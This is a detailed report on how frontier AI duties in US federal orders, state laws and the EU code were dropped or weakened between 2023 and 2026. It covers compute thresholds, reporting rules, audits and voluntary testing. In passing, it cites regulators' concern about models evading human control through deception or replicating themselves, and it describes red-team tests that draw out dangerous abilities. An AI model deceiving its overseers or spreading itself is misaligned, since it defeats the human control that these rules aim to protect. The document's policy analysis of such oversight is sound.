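# Requirements dropped or weakened in frontier AI governance, 2023 to 2026

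## Which duties are at issue, and what does it mean to drop one?

Frontier AI governance is the body of laws, executive orders and codes of practice that place duties on the companies building the most capable AI models. Most of it dates from 2023 or later. In 2023, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argued for licensing powerful models, and the European Union rushed to cover them in its draft AI Act. But by 2025 the US federal government was opposing states' attempts to regulate such models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI texts by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this shift.

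Governments abandoned many of the duties they had written. A dropped duty was in force, or in a published text, but is absent from the text that replaced it. A weakened duty survives, but with a narrower trigger, fewer companies covered, a longer deadline, a lower penalty or less checking by outsiders.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The paper uses capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing power does. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training instead.

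The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or a hundred million billion billion. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023), *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also describes a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running flat out, that cluster would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach the threshold. (Real clusters run slower than their theoretical maximum, so in practice it would take longer.)

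California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same figure. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and a model that crosses it is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Examples of that risk in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale.

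*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, gives three reasons for counting operations. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the firms that run the computers may be able to verify it. Early estimates matter a lot in practice because a company wants to know whether a law applies before it spends money on a model, and nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

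The same report concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, so a threshold becomes outdated, and compute does not measure how widely people use the model. Pistillo and Villalobos, cited in *Beyond Training* (2026), identified four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model, or use more computation when the model answers instead of when it trains. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold, the gap between the EU and US thresholds, in about 20 months. The paper also notes that regulators rely on figures the developers report themselves.

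I would be wrong to call the threshold useless on this evidence.

*Beyond Training* treats the threshold as a useful first screen for models that deserve a closer look. But a legislature can narrow a duty's reach without rewording the duty, by changing the threshold or adding a company-size test.

### Red teams, safety frameworks and audits

Red-team testing is a deliberate attempt to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or get around its safeguards. Testers might try to get weapon-making instructions that the model would normally refuse to give, or have it look for security holes in software. Executive Order 14110 addressed such abilities in "dual-use foundation models", its term for broad models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

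A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Companies wrote such frameworks before any state required them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In each, the company chooses the capability levels that trigger stronger controls. A law that requires a framework therefore holds a developer to its own promises but leaves it considerable freedom in choosing them.

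In a third-party audit, an independent outsider examines whether a developer follows its framework or the law. An audit can cover the whole company, including its security practices and how it makes decisions, whereas red-teaming tests a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication cannot replace an audit, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can review them under a duty of confidentiality and publish a conclusion.

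Few developers had volunteered for external review by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' written commitments to it. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, got 90% for promising annual audits of compliance. Anthropic got 75% for promising reviews that cover procedure but not whether the safeguards work, and OpenAI got 50%. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each got 10%. Because the scores rate only promises, they are weak evidence of what the companies did in private, but they suggest that voluntary practice would not have replaced an audit duty that a legislature deleted.

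### Executive orders, state statutes and the EU code

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, based on powers the president already has. A president can issue one quickly, and a later president can cancel it just as quickly with another order. Some orders create no duties for companies. For example, the one President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government 30 days of early access to new models and forbids agencies to impose licensing, as Defense One (2026) reported.

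A state statute is harder to remove. The legislature must pass it and the governor can veto it, but once it is law, undoing it takes an amendment, a repeal, a court ruling or preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In New York, the governor can also sign a bill on condition that lawmakers change it afterwards, through what is called a chapter amendment. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how Governor Kathy Hochul used one on the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law.

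A president cannot repeal a state statute. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones (Federal Register, 2025). Congress can override state laws by statute, and two proposals would do so. A House proposal from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026), and a Senate draft would override them and let federal officials block unsafe models (Stan, 2026).

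The EU regulates frontier models through a binding law and a voluntary code. The law is the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024 according to Taylor Wessing (2025). It sets broad duties for developers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the code and relying on it, or by other adequate means. Cutting a measure from a draft of the code therefore removes one agreed account of how to meet a legal duty but leaves the duty in force.

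### Four ways to lose a duty

The cases fall into four groups:

- A government can revoke a duty after it has taken effect. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, a date recorded in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.
- A governor can veto it, as Newsom (2024) did in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, which stopped California's first frontier AI bill.
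- Drafters can delete it before the final vote. Legislators added an audit duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and took it out again before the text was final, as CSIS found.
- Lawmakers can keep it and narrow its terms. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports an agreement to replace the act's compute-cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue test and to lower its penalties.

The effect of removing a duty already in force can in principle be measured, because there is a record of who complied, what officials learned and how much compliance cost. There is no such record for a duty that was vetoed or deleted from a draft. SB 1047 never took effect, so any estimate of the veto's effects is a guess about how companies and courts would have behaved. Some proposals were also unusually demanding from the start. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would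 have considered SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. Counting every deletion from an ambitious first draft as a retreat would overstate how much protection the public lost.

The RAISE Act falls in between. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original terms were therefore enacted law for about three months but never took effect.

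Shortening a text does not always weaken it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports a focus on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text, and removing repetition does not weaken a duty. Precision can even make a duty easier to enforce. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and Cooley notes that the amendments added some provisions, including on regulatory oversight. But a cut can also be presented as a clarification, so the only safe method is to compare the duties one at a time. For instance, the SB 1047 bill and the SB 53 law both require developers to report safety incidents, but the deadline went from 72 hours in the bill to 15 days in the law, or 24 hours where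 there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What the duties demand

The kind of duty lost also matters, so the table sorts duties by what a developer has to do. The SB 1047 examples come from the final bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The audit example comes from Illinois, which in July 2026 became the first state to require an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

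| Demand | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Publish information for anyone to read | SB 53: publish a safety framework |
| Report | Send information to a public authority | SB 53: report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Submit to outside checking | Let an independent party examine its compliance | Illinois SB 315: hire an auditor every year |
| Keep a technical capability | Be able to do a specified thing to the model | SB 1047: be able to carry out a full shutdown |
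| Refrain from release | Hold back a model that is too risky | SB 1047: no public release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Pay for harm | Answer financially for damage | SB 1047: face a civil action by the Attorney General |

Disclosure to the public is easy to confuse with reporting to the government. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a developer can fully meet its reporting duty while the public learns little beyond an annual anonymized summary. Both duties let the developer decide whether a model is safe enough, whereas a bar on release takes away part of that decision. Liability applies after someone is harmed, but a company may owe a fine for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt.

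A single law can combine several demands. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and to comply with it, which makes the disclosure closer to a rule of conduct. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. How much verification remains depends heavily on outside checking, one of the demands legislators have repeatedly added and removed.

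### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

Illinois's law takes effect in stages, ending with the audit duty on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Oct 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| 1 Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Taylor Wessing |
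| 29 Aug 2024 | California's legislature completes passage of SB 1047 | California Legislature |
| 29 Sep 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Newsom |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| Mar 2025 | Drafters release the third draft of the EU Code | *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* |
| Jun 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
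| 10 Jul 2025 | The Commission receives the final EU Code | European Commission |
| 2 Aug 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
| 29 Sep 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | AGORA |
| Dec 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Federal Register |
| 19 Dec 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
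| 1 Jan 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | Cooley |
| 27 Mar 2026 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act's chapter amendment | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Jun 2026 | Trump signs a voluntary early-access order | Defense One |
| Jun 2026 | House draft proposes three years of preemption | Roll Call |
| 6 Jul 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315, with annual audits | Levi and colleagues |
| 2 Aug 2026 | AI Act duties become enforceable for new models | European Commission |
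| Sep 2026 | Senate draft combines preemption with a power to block models | Stan |
| Dec 2026 | New York's and Illinois's laws are weeks from taking effect, on 1 Jan 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |

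## What did Executive Order 14110 require developers to report, and what ended in 2025?

The oldest of the dropped requirements came from Biden's Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from AI developers, so a company's legal obligation came from what Commerce later sent it or wrote into regulation. Commerce sent out one mandatory survey, in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so much of what ended then had only been proposed.

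### What companies had to report

The order's text in the Federal Register sets out three kinds of report for developers and another for anyone with enough computing power.

Under the first reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110, a company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or had shown an intent to develop one, had to describe its current and planned training work and the physical and cyber protections around it. Officials could therefore learn about a model before it existed.

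Companies also had to report who owned and held a model's weights, and how they protected them. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, and further training can often remove its safeguards.

The red-team item was more complicated. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for red-team testing. Companies would then report how their models did in tests that followed the guidance, and what they had done to fix any problems. Until the guidance existed, they had to include the results of any tests they had run on these subjects:

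- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it can discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them
- whether it can use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

The wording about tools is vague, but it seems broad enough to cover AI agents, which operate other programs on a user's behalf.

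Section 4.2(a) required developers to report their tests but did not require them to run any. It also gave Commerce no power to block a model that did badly. A developer that tested nothing would have had little to report under this heading, although a blank answer about biological weapons might have drawn officials' attention.

Executive Order 14110 also required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power, even if they didn't build models.

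Biden's order defined a dual-use foundation model largely by what it could do, though the model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters. One of the order's examples was a model that could evade human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it would become dangerous only after easy modifications, or if its developer had added safeguards.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, whether developers had to report depended on how much compute they used to train a model. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take almost twelve days to reach the general threshold and under 17 minutes to reach the biological one. Presumably the drafters set the biological threshold so low because a model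 of DNA or proteins can become dangerous in its field with far less training than a general chatbot needs.

### The Defense Production Act argument

A president needs a statute to make private companies hand over information, and Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defense. The act lets the president demand reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the country's industrial capacity. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS runs export controls and surveys defense-related industries, mostly on topics such as employment, supply chains and production.

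The objection is that the order stretched a defense law to regulate the safety of a commercial technology. Congress granted the power so the government could find out whether industry can supply the military, but the Biden administration used it to ask AI companies whether their products help people make biological weapons.

Commerce replied in its proposed rule, published that September (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and security software already build AI into their products and will need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. Commerce concluded that the government needs to know how many US companies are making such models and whether to encourage more. The government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, since an unpredictable one could cause accidents in military use, and whether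 an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

Commerce also said that the government must prepare for adversaries who use the models. It linked the red-team results on biological weapons and the other named subjects to this need. If tests reveal a dangerous ability, officials can decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or act to prevent theft and misuse of the model.

Most of this is ordinary work for an industrial survey. A military buyer of jet engines, for example, wants to know who makes them and how often they fail. The step about adversaries is harder to justify, but the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, which would plainly cover a biological attack on an American city.

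Commerce made its proposed rule harder to defend in two ways. Section 4.2(a)(i) of the order has three items for developers, but the proposed rule attributes a fourth to it, "other information" about safety and reliability or about risks to national security, which could mean nearly anything. In the press release announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the department also called the reports vital for ensuring that AI meets stringent standards of safety and reliability, but the rule contained no such standards.

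On balance, Commerce had a respectable case for collecting the information, but its case for using the same power to delay a model's release would have been much weaker.

### The 2024 survey and the proposed quarterly reports

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models had to answer it. The press release later called the survey a pilot. The proposed rule confirms that BIS collected information through the survey and refers to companies that "completed" it, so at least some evidently responded.

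The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing developers' answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. The reporting requirement existed to inform the government, and the public would have learned little from it.

A single survey also goes out of date. Frontier training compute was doubling about every six months, so answers from January 2024 would have described models using about a quarter as much compute as those in training a year later. The quarterly reporting system was meant to keep the information current.

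On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed BIS about any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds that it planned for the next six months. BIS would have replied with questions on the order's topics. The company would have had 30 days to answer, another 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification.

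A company planning a very large training run for August 2025 would have had to notify BIS by 15 April, and BIS could have received the company's answers about security by June, before training began. After its first report, a company would have had to keep filing every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to companies organized in the United States (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located there. BIS also changed some of the order's triggers:

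| What triggers a report | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than 10²⁶ operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, networking above 100 gigabits per second, in a single data center | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, networking above 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

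The Biden administration itself planned to drop biological models from the regular reports. The change to the cluster definition would exclude clusters with slower networks but could include those spread over several sites.

BIS also specified how to count operations. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add a third, and the rule counts each such step as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would report half the compute and could stay under the threshold with a model twice as large. For clusters, BIS excluded "sparsity", a technique that makes chips' advertised speeds look higher by skipping zeros in a calculation.

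BIS estimated that this would have covered between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms that exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The lower bound of zero is strange because BIS had already surveyed the industry, but the agency may have been cautious about revealing confidential answers. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if shared among 15 companies. That is eight weeks of work for one person, which is trivial for companies that spend enormous sums on training.

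BIS also wrote that the compute threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 count by the research group Epoch AI. That wording allows for a few exceptions, and BIS wrote it four months before the order was revoked, so it does not establish whether any model had exceeded the threshold by then. Companies could have had something to report either way, because the duty covered planned training runs as well as finished models. The threshold was also about to matter much more. If compute kept doubling every six months, the largest training runs grew about sixteenfold in the two years after BIS wrote this.

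Commenters disagreed about whether BIS was asking for too much. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, argued that the Commerce Department had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. Annual reports could have missed the start of a major training run. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of compute thresholds.

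The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends widening the system with a voluntary channel for reports from company staff and third parties. This would have addressed a weakness in BIS's proposal, which relied on what each company chose to tell BIS about itself.

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Even if BIS had finished the rule extremely quickly, the first notices could hardly have arrived before 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office.

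### The revocation and the unfinished rule

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It lists 78 orders and memoranda for revocation, and Executive Order 14110 is the 59th. The opening statement of purpose covers diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and AI appears only in the title of Executive Order 14110.

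Revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Trump told two of his policy directors to review actions under all the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Later that month he issued Executive Order 14179, which was specifically about AI. As published in the Federal Register (2025), it required his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Executive Order 14110. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American "AI dominance", or propose doing so. Until those changes were made, they had to grant companies every available exemption.

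The Commerce Department kept its authority to collect information under the Defense Production Act because Executive Order 13603, which granted that authority, was not among the 78 revoked actions. In January 2025 the department could still have sent AI companies another survey on its own initiative, but it was no longer instructed to, and the new president's stated policy discouraged it.

The proposed rule seems to have been left unresolved. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduces the department's spring 2025 agenda, which still listed the reporting rule at the final-rule stage months after the revocation. The listing is weak evidence that anyone intended to finish the rule, since old entries can stay on such agendas.

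Commerce does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal of the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda, lists the rule as neither pending nor withdrawn, but it covers only trade regulations, so the omission is weak evidence of the rule's status.

The proposed rule's formal status makes no difference to companies, because proposed rules aren't binding. At most, a later administration might be able to resume the old proposal instead of starting again.

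### Cloud customers

The quarterly reports would have covered only US persons, so a foreign developer could have avoided them while renting American computers over the internet. Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order addressed this gap. US cloud providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses.

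Commerce proposed regulations on 29 January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security compared the checks to the "know your customer" rules that already exist in other industries. (Banks, for example, have to verify who opens an account.)

Akin's *Commerce Issued Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal rested on two orders, Biden's and Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021 on the last full day of his first term. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left the 2021 order in place, and in March 2025 he told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity remained in effect. The general identity checks therefore kept a legal basis, while the duty to report AI training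 runs lost the order that had called for it. Commerce appears not to have finalized or withdrawn the proposal, so the reporting duty has stalled without formally ending.

### Export controls on model weights

In Biden's last week in office, the Commerce Department also issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while most other countries faced caps.

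The Diffusion Rule would also have required a company to get a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, or to transfer them within a foreign country. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the control also covered some weights produced abroad, through a "foreign direct product" rule, which the United States uses to control foreign items made with its technology. Officials could have refused permission to send weights abroad, a much stronger power than the order's reporting duty, under which they would have learned how a company protected its weights.

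The rule never operated in practice, because Commerce announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

A year later, the rule was still legally in effect, although officials had orders not to enforce it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announced rescission in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had published two versions of its announcement, one saying it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It told GAO that the announcement only began the process, and GAO knew of no further steps. GAO concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

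The Commerce Department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world.

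Commerce can still restrict access to a model without the Diffusion Rule, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reports that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it took both models offline for everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions by 30 June, about three weeks later.

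## What did the US federal government put in its place?

The federal government replaced the reporting duty with measures that companies can legally decline. An office in the Commerce Department tests models for developers that agree to it, and since June 2026 developers can also offer national security agencies early access to their models. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House pledge to police themselves.

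### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, announced voluntary testing and research agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the order, developers reported the results of their own tests, whereas the agreements let government staff test the models. So when Trump revoked the order, officials kept what was arguably the better source of evidence about dangerous abilities, but only for companies that volunteered. They lost the prospect of regular reports on planned training runs and the protection of model weights, which officials cannot learn about by testing a finished model.

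In June 2025, Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new job was to be industry's main government contact for testing, concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and resist foreign regulation of American AI companies.

A month later the White House released its AI Action Plan, which Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes as a roadmap for winning the "AI race". The plan still included safety testing. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and of looking for security flaws in rival countries' systems, but CAISI got no power to require anyone to hand over a model.

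On 5 May 2026 the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The new agreements allow tests before and after a model's public release. Developers may also hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions help testers measure what a model can do, since a model with its safeguards in place may refuse to write an attack program that it is able to write.

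### The order Trump cancelled in May 2026

By then some officials wanted more. Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, had shown how quickly AI could find weaknesses across computer networks, and OpenAI had released its own cyber model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* describes Mythos as a major reason for the government's discussions.

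Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. He postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He said he worried that the order would weaken American companies' lead over China. He signed a narrower version twelve days later.

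Accounts differ on how strict the abandoned order was. CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* reports that it had "more compulsory elements". But the lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed text in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the differences it describes are fairly modest. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model instead of 30 (some industry officials had pushed for 14), and it did not route NIST's role through the Commerce Secretary. The leaked draft also seems to have already disclaimed any licensing requirement. If so, cancelling the order took away up to 60 days of testing per model, which is significant but much less than losing a mandatory system.

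Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Sacks secured both the shorter window and the voluntary terms, while some in the administration pushed to make the framework mandatory. This account comes from one unnamed source and is favorable to Sacks, so it deserves some caution.

A decent argument for the shorter window was that companies release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have taken up much of the time between releases. That would have given companies a strong reason not to join a voluntary scheme.

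### How the June 2026 order works

In section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
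3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose together which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. News reports mostly described the period as running up to the public release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still meet the terms.

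The benchmark measures only cyber ability. In 2023 the Biden administration also asked about biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and section 3 covers neither. CAISI can test for such dangers under its own agreements, though the order doesn't name CAISI and leaves the decision about coverage to the NSA. The NSA has expertise in hacking, but a civilian standards body would have found it easier to publish its findings, and foreign customers might have trusted it more.

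Because the benchmark is classified and most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, the people training a model might not know whether the order covers it. A developer could work out for itself whether a model's training exceeded Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it can't do that with a secret test. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a company could otherwise train its model on them, but hiding the pass mark is much harder to justify.

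Trump also specified that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This is narrower than a ban because it does not affect the government's powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers the same month, when it required an export license for foreign access to two Anthropic models.

### The 2023 duty and the 2026 request

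The 2023 column below combines the order's text in the Federal Register with the rules Commerce later proposed. The penalty comes from the Defense Production Act.

| | 2023 reporting duty | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies developing, or planning, models above 10²⁶ training operations (10²³ for biological models), and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models that pass a classified test of cyber ability |
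| What they hand over | Training plans, security measures, ownership of model weights, red-team results | Access to the model itself |
| When | One survey in January 2024, then proposed quarterly reports covering the next six months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Consequence of refusal | Up to a $10,000 fine or a year in prison for willful refusal | None in the order |
| Who sees the result | The Commerce Department, which in most cases may not publish it | The NSA and other agencies, which may share assessments with developers |

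The 2026 request is better in that officials with access to a model don't have to trust the company's summary of its own tests. But the government now hears about a model shortly before release, when the developer has already spent the money to develop it and is eager to release it.

The order may be less voluntary than it looks. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the administration has ways to penalize a company that refuses. In March 2026 it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models in autonomous weapons. Defense contractors then had to verify that they did not use Anthropic's models in government work. That dispute had nothing to do with testing, but other companies will have noticed how the administration responded to a refusal.

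Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck told CPO Magazine that the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority". He thinks the open question is whether Congress will tie the reviews to government contracts or export approvals. Diana Kelley of Noma Security added that voluntary standards can gain force once customers, insurers and auditors expect them.

Large American developers with government business would probably find it hard to refuse informal pressure from officials, but that pressure isn't equivalent to a duty. Companies have no published rule to check their obligations against, and the pressure can disappear when officials lose interest or want something else from the company.

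### Carrying out the order

The companies helped shape the framework they would be asked to follow. In early July the government was negotiating with them over benchmarks, timelines and who could access new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then reviewed a draft.

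The administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework. An official confirmed two days later that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. White House staff went through it with technology companies on 4 August.

Some of the contents leaked. The framework would not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, according to three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption is understandable, since open models are less capable than the best closed ones and many come from Chinese developers that would be unlikely to volunteer, but it leaves a serious gap. Testing before release matters more for open models, because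 a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model did not exempt open models.

In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their complaint that the secrecy favors the biggest companies, because the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews. The exemption for open models weakens this complaint for some of those developers, but they would need to see the framework to know that they were exempt.

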